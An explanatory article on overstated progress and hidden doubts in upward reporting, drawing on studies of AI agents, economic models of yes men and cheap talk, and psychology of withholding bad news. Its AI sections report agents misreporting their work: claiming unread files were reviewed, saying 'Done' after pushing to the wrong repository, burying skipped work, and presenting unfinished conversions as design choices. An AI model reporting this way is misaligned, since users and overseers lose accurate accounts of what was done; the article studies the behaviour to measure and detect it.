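# Why subordinates, intelligence services and AI systems overstate progress or hide doubts

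## What counts as overstating progress or hiding doubt?

Overstating progress means telling the person who assigned the work that it has gone further or better than it has. Hiding doubt means keeping from that person a reservation about the work or its conclusions. Both happen wherever people depend on accounts of things they did not see, including in companies, ministries and the intelligence agencies that brief political leaders. Scholars of management and sociology have long studied this as "deception in upward communication", where "upward" means from a subordinate to a superior. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, asked whether AI systems that carry out tasks for people do the same.

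The principal is the person or body that assigns work and relies on the report about it. The reporter is the employee, agency or AI system that reports to the principal. The reporter is usually much closer to the work than the principal, and checking takes up the time that delegation was supposed to save the principal.

A report is the reporter's account of the work. The record is the evidence of what the reporter did, such as files, logs, minutes and test results. Suppose a manager asks a reviewer to go through ten files and write up any problems, and the reviewer reads seven. If the reviewer writes "all ten reviewed", that is an overclaim, a statement that makes the work sound more complete or better than it was and that the record contradicts. If the reviewer lists the problems in the seven files and never mentions the other three, that is an omission, which leaves out a gap, failure or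 doubt that the manager would want to know about. If the reviewer writes that three files are still unread, that is an admission.

The reviewer did the same amount of work in each version, but an admission lets the manager send someone to read the other three files or decide that seven is enough. After an overclaim or an omission, the manager has no reason to do either. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) sorts incomplete file reviews by AI systems into these same groups and calls both overclaims and omissions "misleading".

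Real cases can closely resemble the invented one. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when people delegate to AI systems, paraphrases a user who found that the system had not updated one of 15 files, despite reporting that it had.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, distinguish the accuracy of a report from the success of the work, since a reporter can describe an unfinished task accurately or a successful one inaccurately. In one of their cases, an AI system had to update an existing proposal on a shared software project. It merged the code, ran 225 tests that all passed, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the proposal had not changed. The report was easy to accept partly because the merge and the tests were real.

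### When does a record contradict a report?

Researchers use different criteria for overstatement. *AgentSWE* (2026), a study in which AI systems build other AI systems, counts a builder's report as unsupported only when the builder's own records contradict it. A report does not count as unsupported just because the product later fails a test that the builder never saw. Yang and colleagues also mark a claim as unfaithful when it is broader or more certain than the records justify, though they grant that an unsupported claim is not necessarily false.

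The wider standard requires judgement about how much support is enough. In one report that Yang and colleagues examined, an AI system stated that an installation command had generated a file. The file was absent beforehand and the command succeeded, but nobody checked for it afterwards. The researchers' automated detector flagged the claim, but the human annotators accepted it because the command normally creates that file.

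Even the narrow standard depends on what the words in the claim mean, such as whether reading the first line of a file counts as "reviewing" it. Smyth and colleagues use a lenient rule, which credits a whole file once a single line unique to that file has reached the AI system. A system that glanced at all ten files could write "all ten reviewed" without being counted as overclaiming. The rule misses some shallow work, but the overclaims it catches are hard to dispute, because in each case the system saw no line unique to the file it claimed to have reviewed.

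### Quieter forms

A reviewer can also hide the three unread files without stating a falsehood, by mentioning them in the last paragraph of a long document, where a busy manager will not get to them. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, describes this habit in two models from the AI company Anthropic. Their write-ups sometimes included a section on limitations, but the wording did not make clear that the model had skipped part of the task. Greenblatt based the essay on his own use of the models, mostly for hard tasks that are difficult to check, and he warns that this behavior is probably less common in more typical use.

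The reviewer can also do an easier job than the one the manager set, such as reading summaries of three files instead of the files themselves. Greenblatt also saw this when he asked a model to convert a program to a different style of code that would allow interruptions. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. Its summary described this as an "additive approach" that preserved backward compatibility, which made the unfinished work look like a design decision. Guo and colleagues tested for a simpler substitution. They made a file unreadable and left a readable one with a similar name beside it, to see whether the AI system would answer from the wrong file without mentioning the switch.

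A report can also hide doubt by stating a suspicion as fact. The reviewer suspects that an error in file four caused last month's billing fault, but writes that it did. Yang and colleagues describe an AI system that was trying to find out why an application played no sound. It delegated an assessment, which suggested that one component might not be receiving audio. In its final report, the system stated that the component "doesn't carry audio data" and that this caused the silence, although no test had isolated that component as the cause.

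Finally, the reviewer can agree with what the manager already thinks. If the manager has remarked that the files look fine, a reviewer who noticed a problem may leave the remark uncorrected. In AI systems this is called sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes its answers less accurate. Smyth and colleagues distinguish it from overclaiming because sycophancy requires an opinion for the model to agree with, and their instructions to the models contain none.

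Agreement of this kind may leave no trace in the record. Identifying it also requires the reporter's private assessment, which is what the reporter judges to be true, whether or not it says so. A report overstates progress when it claims more than the record supports, and it hides doubt when it differs from the private assessment. Either can happen without the other. Someone who reads all ten files and thinks the figures in the ninth look wrong, but reports only the count, has hidden a doubt even though the count is accurate. Someone who reads seven, miscounts and sincerely writes "ten" has overstated progress but hidden nothing. Historians can sometimes recover a person's private assessment from diaries, letters or later testimony, but it is an open question whether an AI system has one to recover.

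### AI agents and their training

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps with tools and then writes a final report. The term has no settled definition. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) lists loose properties instead of choosing an existing definition. These include the ability to reach a goal without exact instructions and to act with little human mediation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers connect a general-purpose model to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer interface, using software they call scaffolding. The model produces a request, for instance to open a file. The scaffolding carries it out and returns the contents to the model as text, and the model produces the next request. After dozens or hundreds of these steps, the agent writes its final report as a closing message to the user.

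The transcript is the log of all those steps. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing agents, defines it as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. The guide separates the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the agent stops. An agent may write "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. The transcript and the outcome both belong to the record. In one respect this record is better than anything a manager has on a human reviewer, because an agent cannot open a file without leaving an entry, whereas nobody logs which pages a colleague read. The entries are also in the text from which the model writes its report, so the agent already has the evidence against an overclaim. Smyth and colleagues use this to distinguish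 overclaiming from hallucination, the usual word for false statements by AI models, which researchers judge against the input or against facts about the world.

Reinforcement learning scores a model's outputs and makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. It follows a longer stage in which the model learns general patterns from trillions of examples of text and other content. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes training on human preferences, where people judge what counts as a good answer, from training on verifiable tasks such as mathematics and code, where answers can be right or wrong. According to Smyth and colleagues, developers training agents often give one score to an entire attempt rather than scoring each step.

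The grader is whatever produces the score: a person, a program or another model. The same three types are used to test finished agents. In Anthropic's comparison, programs are fast and cheap but can reject a good answer in an unexpected form. Models can grade open-ended work but need to be calibrated against human judgement. Human experts set the standard but are slow and expensive. A grader that inspects the database can check whether the flight exists, while one that reads only the agent's closing message has no more to go on than a manager who sees only the reviewer's write-up.

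### A formal definition

Guo and colleagues, who built a benchmark of tasks with broken tools and missing files, put the idea into a formula. Let g be the goal that the user set, τ (tau) the transcript and R the final report. Let Φ (phi) be a function that judges success, and that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. It can make that judgement from the transcript or from the report. The report overstates when

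Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

or in words, when success judged from the report exceeds success judged from the record. Since Φ has only two values, this happens in exactly one situation: the report looks like success and the record is one of failure.

In the ten-file example, the goal is to review all ten, so the record scores 0 whatever the reviewer writes. Reporting "All ten reviewed" scores 1, which is higher than the record's score, so it overstates progress. Admitting the gap scores 0, so it does not. If the reviewer lists findings without mentioning the three unread files, the score depends on whether the reader assumes the reviewer read them. Most managers would, and in that case the omission also counts as overstatement.

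The formula treats a reviewer who read nine files the same as one who read none, although allowing Φ to take intermediate values would fix this. A report could then be worth 1.0 and the record 0.7. The formula also scores the task as a whole, so it misses false statements about a successful task. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an agent correctly created four new to-do files but reported that the total had risen from 6 to 14, when it had risen to 10. If the task counts as a success, the record scores 1 and no report can score higher. The definition that Smyth and colleagues use would catch the miscount because it applies to each assertion about the work, whether or not the task succeeded. Neither definition does much to identify a private doubt that was never recorded.

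The formula deliberately leaves out intent. Guo and colleagues call the behaviour "agentic upward deception", and although deception ordinarily implies an aim to mislead, they say they do not mean a policy the agent has learned out of malice. Their scoring depends on disclosure, so an agent that invents the contents of a file and tells the user that they are invented counts as honest. Smyth and colleagues likewise state that their criterion requires no inference about intent. This helps with measurement, because anyone with the report and the transcript can apply the test. It also means that a high rate of overstatement, in people or in machines, is not enough to show that they are lying.

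### Three causes that look alike

A reviewer who has read only seven of ten files might report "All ten reviewed" for at least three reasons. In deliberate misreporting, the reviewer knows that three files are unread and writes "ten" anyway. In self-deception, the wish to be finished has led the reviewer to believe that looking at the titles of those three was enough. In honest error, the reviewer wrongly believes that the review is complete, but no wish shaped that belief. The folder display may have hidden three of the files, for example. The manager receives the same sentence in each case, and a log of opened files would look the same too.

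*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) offers two explanations for the poor record of such projects, delusion and deception. A planner whose cost forecast is too low may have fooled herself or may have set it low on purpose to win approval, and no one can tell which from the forecast alone. The uncertainty is greater with AI agents. In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt suspects a mixture of habits from training and something like motivated reasoning, and doubts that the models are pursuing a plan to mislead. He also allows that some of what he saw may be innocent mistakes that a more capable model would not make.

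A collection of reports can show whether errors lean in one direction, which a single report cannot. Careless counting should produce some mistakes that flatter the reporter and some that do not. In *AgentSWE*, the records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 reports in which the builder admitted partial completion or failure. However, the numbers are small, and a builder who admits failure makes fewer claims that the records could contradict. If the pattern holds up, it is evidence against honest error as the whole explanation. It cannot separate self-deception from deliberate misreporting, since both make reports too favourable.

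## Why would a rational subordinate shade a report?

Economists have worked out several situations in which an employee of ordinary honesty does better by shading a report, which means deliberately tilting it away from what the evidence suggests. In their models, they specify what each side knows and wants, then look for an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which neither side could do better by changing only its own part. "Rational" means only that the reporter picks whichever report best serves his aims, which may be selfish, such as a raise, or public-spirited, such as a good decision by the principal.

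In equilibrium, the principal understands the reporter's motives and allows for them, so the shading does not mislead her on average. She still loses information, because reporters who saw different things send her the same report.

### Saying what the boss already thinks

Many jobs have no output that a firm can easily count. Prendergast (1999), surveying research on incentives, explains that if a firm pays for the few tasks it can measure, workers neglect the rest. Firms therefore tend to judge workers in complex jobs by a supervisor's opinion.

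Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, studied how honesty suffers when a worker's pay depends on his manager's opinion. Suppose a worker has to find out how many months a project needs. The manager cannot see how hard he looks into it, and nobody will learn the true number in time to settle his pay. She can only compare his report with her own rough estimate, so she pays him more the closer he comes to it. This gives him a reason to work, because her estimate bears some relation to the truth and careful research will usually bring him nearer to both. But if he can guess her estimate, he can earn more by shifting his report toward it and away from what he found.

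Suppose his research points to 10 months, and a remark of hers suggests that she thinks 16. His research and her opinion may each miss the truth, and the remark may misrepresent her opinion. Suppose also that these three errors are independent, each with a variance (average squared error) of 1, and that nobody had any expectation about the number beforehand (a flat prior).

The worker now wants to predict her opinion. Two errors separate his research from her opinion, his own and hers, so as a predictor it has a variance of 2. Only one error separates the remark from her opinion, so it has a variance of 1. The best prediction weights each source by one divided by its variance:

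(½ × 10 + 1 × 16) / (½ + 1) = 21 / 1.5 = 14

He reports 14 months. If he had used the same two clues to estimate the project's true length, he would have reversed the weights and arrived at 12. The manager would rather have the plain 10, since she already knows her own opinion and can do the averaging herself.

She cannot easily work out the 10 from his report of 14. A worker whose research indicated 16 and who believed she thought 13 would also report 14. If she knows his method, she can triple his report and subtract twice her own opinion, which gives 42 − 32 = 10 if she does think 16. But if the remark misled him and she thinks 15, the same correction gives 12. Over many such cases, her corrected figure has a variance of 5 around the truth, compared with 1 for his research.

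The pay scheme also does badly at rewarding work, its original purpose. If a worker does the research and reports it honestly, the squared distance between his report and his boss's opinion averages 2. If he does no research and repeats her hint, it averages only 1, so he earns more. If he does the research and blends in the hint, it averages ⅔.

This is why a firm may prefer weaker incentive pay. On a flat salary the worker gains nothing by saying 14 and may as well say 10. Reducing incentive pay without removing it also helps if he dislikes misleading her. Suppose this dislike grows with the square of the distance between his report and 10, just as his lost pay grows with the square of the distance between his report and her opinion. If the two matter equally to him, he reports 12, and if pay matters a third as much as candour, he reports 11. But weaker incentives also give him less reason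 to do the research at all. Prendergast concludes that it may be optimal for firms to give up incentive contracts to keep workers honest. He also expects decisions to become more centralised than they would be if workers had no urge to conform.

Economists have disputed whether firms must choose between effort and honesty. In a reply to Prendergast, *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 2000) argued that a well-designed contract can get both. In the example, the manager could ask the worker for two numbers, his research result and his guess at her opinion, then calculate the 14 herself and pay him by its distance from her opinion. He would gain nothing by altering either number. But she would need to know how reliable each source is, and he would have to admit in writing that he had been guessing what she wanted to hear. In workplaces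 with cruder pay schemes, the conflict remains.

The model also fits some real managers badly. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that a manager in Prendergast's model should hide her opinion until she has the report, whereas managers surrounded by yes men usually make their opinions plain. The post suggests that managers may want to display dominance, or that their own superiors may judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them, in which case managers gain by letting subordinates know what they think.

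Scrutiny from above can make things worse. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, list yes men among the problems created when a firm monitors its supervisors' decisions directly. They argue that firms instead tie pay less closely to performance and allocate rewards by bureaucratic procedure. Nyman and Cummins, in *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, modelled employees competing for a promotion and found that they defer too much when the supervisor starts with a strong opinion and little further information arrives. In their model, the firm may respond by making the prize larger rather than by weakening incentives.

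This argument assumes that the truth stays hidden until after the worker is paid. If it comes out sooner, the principal can pay for accuracy directly, for instance by using scoring rules, as is done with some forecasters. Otherwise, anyone rewarded by a judge with opinions has the same incentive as the worker to shade reports toward those opinions. The grader that scores an AI model's outputs in training may be such a judge.

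### Conformity in the laboratory

Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval (2012), in *Ingratiation and Favoritism*, tested whether people adjust their opinions for a boss who controls their pay, and whether the boss rewards them for it. They put participants in groups of one manager and three workers. Everyone first gave an opinion on four topics concerning artistic tastes and policy issues. The workers then performed a task, and the manager, who could look at both their performance and their opinions, assigned them unequal payoffs.

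The experiment had three versions. In the baseline, workers could not change their opinions. In the ingratiation version, a worker learned the manager's opinion and could revise his own before the manager saw it. The third version also allowed revisions, but a random draw assigned the payoffs, so agreeing with the manager could not increase the worker's payoff. Any movement towards the manager's opinion in this version reflected a taste for conformity, and any extra movement in the ingratiation version was strategic.

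A majority of workers changed their opinions after learning the manager's. Some did so even when payoffs were random, but most of the conformity was strategic. Workers who had performed worse conformed more, as if to make up for it. Robin and colleagues cite a similar result from outside the laboratory: Westphal and Stern (2006) found that managers at large American companies used personal influence as a substitute for elite credentials when seeking board seats. In the experiment, people conformed less on matters they cared about and more on hotly debated policy questions, where they may have feared a penalty for open disagreement.

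The strategy worked. Most managers rewarded the best performers, but a significant proportion also favoured workers who shared their opinions. Managers did this more in the baseline, where workers could not fake agreement, which suggests that they partly discounted agreement that might be strategic.

Further versions tested possible remedies. Workers conformed less when changing an opinion cost them money. When the manager's own pay depended on the workers' output, performance counted for more in her decisions, but opinions still mattered and workers flattered just as much. A less noisy measure of performance also made it count for more, though by slightly less.

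These opinions had nothing to do with the task, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about work reports. A worker who pretends to share the manager's taste in art does not distort any information she needs, whereas the worker in Prendergast's model does, and without any hope that she will like him better. The experiment does support the model's underlying assumption that many people will give an insincere opinion for a better chance of reward. It also suggests that the habit can persist after managers change what they reward.

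### Reports that nobody can check

A reporter can conform to the principal's opinion only if she has one. He may also shade a report because he wants a different decision from the one she would make if she knew what he knows. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much he can still tell her.

Suppose a unit head reports to a finance director on what share of a fund a project deserves. The share is between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely beforehand. The director wants to grant exactly the deserved share, and her loss is the square of the gap between the two. The unit head wants the project to get 0.1 more than it deserves, and his loss is the square of the gap between the grant and that higher figure. She knows his bias but cannot check his report, and he faces no penalty for lying. Economists call this cheap talk.

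The subordinate cannot report exact figures and have his superior believe them. If she took them at face value, he would write 0.6 for a project that deserves 0.5. If she learned to subtract 0.1, he would write 0.7. He would exaggerate more each time she corrected for it, so no exact figure could keep a stable meaning.

Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium the reporter conveys, in effect, only which of several bands the truth lies in. Suppose the unit head can say "low" or "high", with a dividing line at c. On hearing "low", the director grants the middle of the lower band, c/2. On hearing "high", she grants the middle of the upper band, (1 + c)/2. The line holds only if a unit head whose project deserves exactly c does not mind which word he uses. His preferred grant, c + 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between the two grants on offer:

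c + 0.1 = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2]

This gives c = 0.3. A report of "below 0.3" brings a grant of 0.15, and a report of "above 0.3" brings 0.65. If the project deserves 0.2, the unit head wants it to get 0.3. The lower grant is 0.15 too small and the higher one is 0.35 too large, so he tells the truth. The grants are so far apart that he can't exaggerate by a small amount.

He cannot convey anything finer, because with three bands and a bias of b, the lowest band would have a width of (1 − 12b)/3, which is negative when b is 0.1. A bias of 0.05 leaves room for three bands, with lines at about 0.13 and 0.47. With two bands, the line is at ½ − 2b, so it moves down as the bias grows and reaches zero when b is 0.25. At that bias or above, a unit head just below any proposed line would rather say "high". No unit head then says "low", so the director learns nothing from the report.

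Both sides lose from this. The director's average squared loss is about 0.031 with two bands, compared with zero if she had full information and about 0.083 if she had none. The unit head's average loss is about 0.041 with two bands. If she always knew the truth, it would be 0.01, because she would always grant 0.1 less than he wants. He would therefore bind himself to exact reporting if he could, but once she trusted his reports, he would do better by exaggerating.

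The model may help explain why so many progress reports use broad labels such as "on track" and "at risk". A vague label may be the most informative report that a reader who knows about the reporter's bias would believe, even though it looks like evasion. If a manager demands a precise percentage from the same reporter, the number she gets may contain no more information than the label did.

The bands are also an upper limit on how informative the reports can be, because cheap talk always has another equilibrium in which the director ignores the reports and the unit head has no reason to make them informative. The particular numbers depend on a one-off exchange about a single quantity, with a bias that the director knows exactly. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect statements in the original proof and supplies a correct version, but the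 general theorem still holds.

A subordinate can also shade a recommendation. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) considers an adviser who helps a principal choose among several projects. They agree about the projects' merits, but only the principal cares about the value of turning them all down. The adviser may tilt his advice towards a project that looks better, even when both of them would gain from choosing another, because she might reject the other project if he recommended it.

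### Facts that the reporter can prove

Reports often come with evidence, such as test results or signed contracts. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces a separate line of theory to 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom, in which a reporter can withhold information but cannot lie about it. In this setting, the principal should treat silence as bad news.

Suppose a software team has tested its product and has a score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally likely. The team wants its manager to think as well of the product as possible. It can show her the score or keep quiet, but it cannot fake one. If she responded to silence by assuming the average score of 50, every team with more than 50 would show its result. Silence would then mean a score below 50, with an average of 25, so teams with more than 25 would show theirs too. The same reasoning repeats at 12.5 and below, until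 only a team with a score of zero has nothing to gain by showing it. Economists call this process unravelling, and it lets the manager learn every team's score without ordering anyone to disclose it.

The argument fails if she does not know whether the team has a score at all. Say there is an even chance that the team never ran the test. Silence may now come from a team with a poor result or from a team with none, and the manager has to give it some value, v, that averages over both. A team with a score discloses it only if the score is above v. The silent group therefore consists of the untested half, whose products would have scored 50 on average, and the tested teams with scores below v, which average v/2:

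v = [½ × 50 + ½ × (v/100) × (v/2)] / [½ + ½ × (v/100)]

The solution is about 41. Any team that scored less than 41 keeps quiet, and the manager cannot tell it from a team that did not run the test. This hurts the untested teams, because the manager now values their products at 41 instead of 50. Unravelling stops because the untested teams cannot prove that they have nothing to hide, and their presence keeps up the manager's estimate of a silent team's product. Even if nine teams in ten have run the test, those with scores below about 24 still keep quiet.

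Similar reasoning can lead a manager to hide information from a worker. In *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations*, de Bettignies and Zabojnik (2013) study a manager who may have verifiable information about a project and who asks a worker to find out more. If she shares what she knows, he may put in less effort, so she sometimes pretends to know nothing. The worker understands this and holds back some effort even when she really is uninformed. She would do better if she could commit in advance to sharing more often. De Bettignies and Zabojnik also find that a manager who is more likely to have information is more likely to share it, which matches the fall from 41 to 24 in the example.

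If a manager knows that the team ran a test, she can safely infer that the result was bad when the report leaves it out. She can infer much less from an omission if she doesn't know which tests the team ran. Asking for a list of tests can therefore be more useful than asking for good news about them, provided the team cannot leave a test off the list.

### Wanting to look competent

So far the reporter has wanted money or a particular decision. But people also care what their reports reveal about their own ability, and this can lead them to suppress evidence even when nobody pays them to agree.

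Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers worried about their standing in the labour market may copy other managers' investments and ignore substantial private information. Suppose two managers decide one after the other on similar investments. Each has an even chance of being able, and neither knows whether she is. An able manager's private information is right 90 per cent of the time and a less able manager's 50 per cent, so a manager of unknown ability is right 70 per cent of the time. At the start, the investment has a 60 per cent chance of success.

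The first manager gets favourable information, which raises the chance of success to about 78 per cent, and she invests. The second gets unfavourable information that is exactly as reliable as hers, so the two cancel out and the chance returns to 60 per cent.

Onlookers will judge him by how his decision turns out. If they assume it honestly reflects his information, being right raises their estimate of the chance that he is able from 50 to about 64 per cent, and being wrong lowers it to about 17 per cent. Investing has a 60 per cent chance of proving right, so their estimate will average about 45 per cent if he invests and about 36 per cent if he holds back. He therefore invests, and nobody learns of his unfavourable information. If success earns the firm 1 million and failure loses it 2 million, his choice costs the firm 200,000 on average.

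Scharfstein and Stein believed that this kind of herding required able managers to make similar mistakes. If able people tend to see the same thing, disagreement suggests that at least one of the two managers is not able, so the second has a reason to avoid it. In a comment on the paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that the requirement for similar mistakes matters only in a special case of the original model. For instance, when the starting odds are 50 per cent, conflicting information leaves the second manager exactly undecided, and he needs a shared tendency to err as a reason to copy the first. At almost any other odds he may herd without it, as he does in the example above, where the two managers' errors are independent.

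Copying can also be innocent, because the first manager's decision is real evidence. If the gain from success equalled the loss from failure, a 60 per cent chance would justify the second investment too. Ottaviani and Sørensen distinguish between people who herd because they learn from earlier decisions and people who herd to protect their reputations. They show that both can behave the same way, so a principal cannot tell from her advisers' agreement alone which kind of herding she is seeing. Their version of the model assumes that managers care only about reputation. A manager with a large personal stake in the investment would have more reason to use his own information.

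A reporter may also stick to his own earlier reports. Li (2003) studied agents who report more than once on the same question while their information changes. Those less confident that their information has improved repeat their early report more often. A project manager who forecast a spring launch in January, for example, may keep forecasting it in March to look consistent. Asking for several reports can still help the principal, because it may show how able the agent is and how strongly he believes what he says. But asking for an additional report can distort the earlier ones, and in some conditions she does better to wait for a single final report.

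### Wanting to look unbiased

In Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001), a reporter may lie to the principal even though both want exactly the same thing. Morris's example is a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she tells a policymaker so, he will think it more likely that she is racist and discount her advice on other questions. She may therefore recommend affirmative action purely so that he will listen to her later.

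The same logic applies to an engineer who finds a fault in a project that has opponents inside the firm. Suppose faulty and sound projects are equally common, and a sincere engineer's tests are right 80 per cent of the time. Half the engineers are sincere, and the rest want the project scaled back and report a fault whatever they find. A manager who hears "no fault" knows that the engineer is sincere and puts the chance of a fault at 20 per cent. If she hears "fault", she cannot tell whether the engineer is sincere and puts the chance at only 60 per cent, although she would put it at 80 if she knew he was.

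Now suppose the fault is real and everyone later sees it. The sincere engineer who reported it still loses standing. When there is a fault, opponents of the project always report it, while sincere engineers report it only 80 per cent of the time. The manager's estimate of the probability that she is sincere therefore drops from 50 to about 44 per cent. If there had turned out to be no fault, it would have dropped to about 17 per cent. Reporting "no fault" would have raised it to 100 per cent in either case.

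The engineer has to weigh this against the harm of a bad decision now. Morris measures that harm by the square of the gap between the manager's decision and the right one. By this measure, hiding the fault is worthwhile in this example only if later decisions together matter more than about twelve times as much as the present one. A sincere engineer would therefore report a grave fault, but she might keep quiet about a minor one early in a long project, when most of the decisions she hopes to influence are still to come.

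As sincere engineers begin to hide faults, reporting one becomes stronger evidence of hostility to the project. The penalty for reporting grows, so more sincere engineers hide faults. Eventually the project's opponents stop reporting faults too, since nobody would believe them. Morris shows that if the good adviser cares enough about her reputation, no information gets through, including good news.

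Morris identifies two benefits to weigh against this loss, so principals should not necessarily ignore advisers' reputations. Concern for reputation makes biased advisers moderate their advice, and the principal may learn who is biased in time for later decisions. Which effect is largest depends on the circumstances.

Reputation can even push reporters to disagree. In Kim and Ryu's model in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, a subordinate has good reason to follow an instruction because it contains information. But if only he knows how accurate his own evidence is, he may defy the instruction to suggest that his evidence is excellent. Chen and Ishida's *Careerist experts and political incorrectness* (2015) extends the idea to bias and shows that unbiased experts sometimes deliberately take an unpopular position for the sake of their reputations. This could happen where listeners have come to see the safe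 opinion as calculated. A manager who tells her staff she admires people who stand up to her may then receive objections that they do not believe.

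## How do doubts get lost inside organisations?

People tend to hold back bad news even when nobody will reward or punish them for it. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this tendency the mum effect in 1970, from the phrase "keeping mum". The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* explains that they designed an experiment to rule out more obvious reasons for silence, such as a history between the messenger and the recipient or an expected punishment for the messenger.

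*Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes an experiment with 36 participants. While each was doing a task, an experimenter came in with a message that somebody who had not arrived yet should call home about either good or bad news. The experimenters left, and soon afterwards an assistant playing the missing person walked in. All but one of the participants mentioned the message. When the news was good, 82 per cent also said so, but only 26 per cent did when it was bad, even after the assistant asked whether they knew anything else about the call.

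In a follow-up in 1972, Tesser, Rosen and Conlee varied who walked in. When a bystander walked in, 85 per cent of participants said whether the other person's news was good or bad. When the person concerned walked in, everyone passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. The office equivalent would be a team that discusses a failing project among themselves but doesn't mention the failure to the executive who ordered it.

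Researchers disagree about why people hesitate to share bad news. They may fear making a bad impression, or they may dislike upsetting others. *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News* (Dibble, 2008) reports that earlier studies mostly supported fear of a bad impression, but most of them had tested strangers. In Dibble's experiment, 165 participants gave test scores to either a close friend or a stranger. They took longer to deliver low scores, and friendship made no clear difference to the delay. A later experiment with 309 participants, reported in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, pointed instead to a private fear of distressing the recipient.

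An older field study also suggests that fear of making a bad impression is not the whole explanation. In *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), researchers left postcards on public transport in five European cities, as if someone had lost them. Finders posted more of the cards with good news than of those with bad news, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. The finders had little reason to worry about what a stranger would think of them.

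Messengers can also soften bad news as they deliver it. In the recorded conversations Dibble studied, messengers questioned the test's validity only when the score was low, which gave the recipient a reason to ignore the score.

The mum effect may weaken when passing on the news is clearly someone's job. Head and colleagues asked 35 students to play middle managers and tell the supervisors under them whether the company had approved various budget requests. The researchers expected the students to put refusals in a memo, but the students usually chose to deliver them in person. However, the students were giving bad news to people with less power than their own characters had.

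### From subordinate to superior

Subordinates with bad news may also worry about their jobs or promotions. Athanassiades (1972), in *Communication Distortion*, found a link between how secure police subordinates felt and how they distorted what they told their superiors. In 1973 Athanassiades treated distortion as a way for subordinates to pursue their own goals, and studied how it varied with their needs. Charles O'Reilly combined laboratory experiments with field surveys in *The Intentional Distortion of Information in Organizational Communication* (1978). He found that people suppressed more information when they distrusted the recipient, especially if the information reflected badly on them.

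Fulk and Mani (1986) found that subordinates distorted and withheld more information when their superiors withheld information from them, according to Hubbell's review in *Why Do Subordinates Lie to Their Superiors?* (2000). A manager who hides what she knows to keep a worker motivated, as in de Bettignies and Zabojnik's model, may therefore get worse information from that worker.

Not every study finds such links. *The Distortion of Upward Communication in Military Organizations* tested whether four characteristics of senior civilian employees of the US Army, including the quality of their relationship with their superior, predicted their inclination to distort bad news. The evidence was inconclusive for all four. Much of this research also relies on questionnaires about how people communicate, with no records to check the answers against.

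Managers may not notice that their staff are holding back criticism. *Critical upward feedback in organisations* reports a survey of 146 staff of a health care organisation, detailed interviews with 15 of them and six focus groups. It found that staff seldom gave senior managers informal criticism of their decisions, and that the feedback they did give was too positive. The senior managers did not know this, so they could not allow for it, unlike the principals in the economists' models.

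### Project status reports

Software projects are a useful place to measure how often people shade their reports, because project managers regularly tell executives how far the work has got, and executives cannot easily judge unfinished software. The best-known figures come from *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting* (Snow, Keil and Wallace, 2007), which surveyed 56 experienced project managers. According to *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article by Keil and three other researchers, the managers surveyed biased their reports 60 per cent of the time, and the bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic.

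Out of every 100 reports, about 40 were unbiased, more than 40 made the project look better than it was and fewer than 20 made it look worse. Flattery does not explain the pessimistic reports very well. A project manager may write one to get extra staff or a later deadline, or to get credit for rescuing a project that was never in much trouble. As in Crawford and Sobel's model, whether he makes the project look better or worse depends on the decision he wants.

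A biased report can be more accurate than a sincere one. *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (2015) separates error, which is a manager's mistake about the true status, from bias, which is the gap between what he believes and what he reports. Suppose a project is 60 per cent complete, but its manager thinks it is 70 per cent complete and reports 80. His report is 20 points too high, with 10 points due to error and 10 to bias. Another manager who makes the same mistake but subtracts 10 points to be safe will report 60, which is correct although he doesn't believe it. Keil and his co-authors suggest that the most accurate reports come from pessimists.

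*Positive Psychology in Information Technology Project Management* describes the "ninety percent" syndrome, in which project managers exaggerate how much of the work is complete. A manager who reports 90 per cent may be hiding the remaining problems, or may not have found them yet.

*Biased project status reports*, a survey of 91 information systems professionals working on government projects, found more bias in reports on projects that were large, important or weakly controlled. Executives are likely to care most about accurate reports on the large and important ones.

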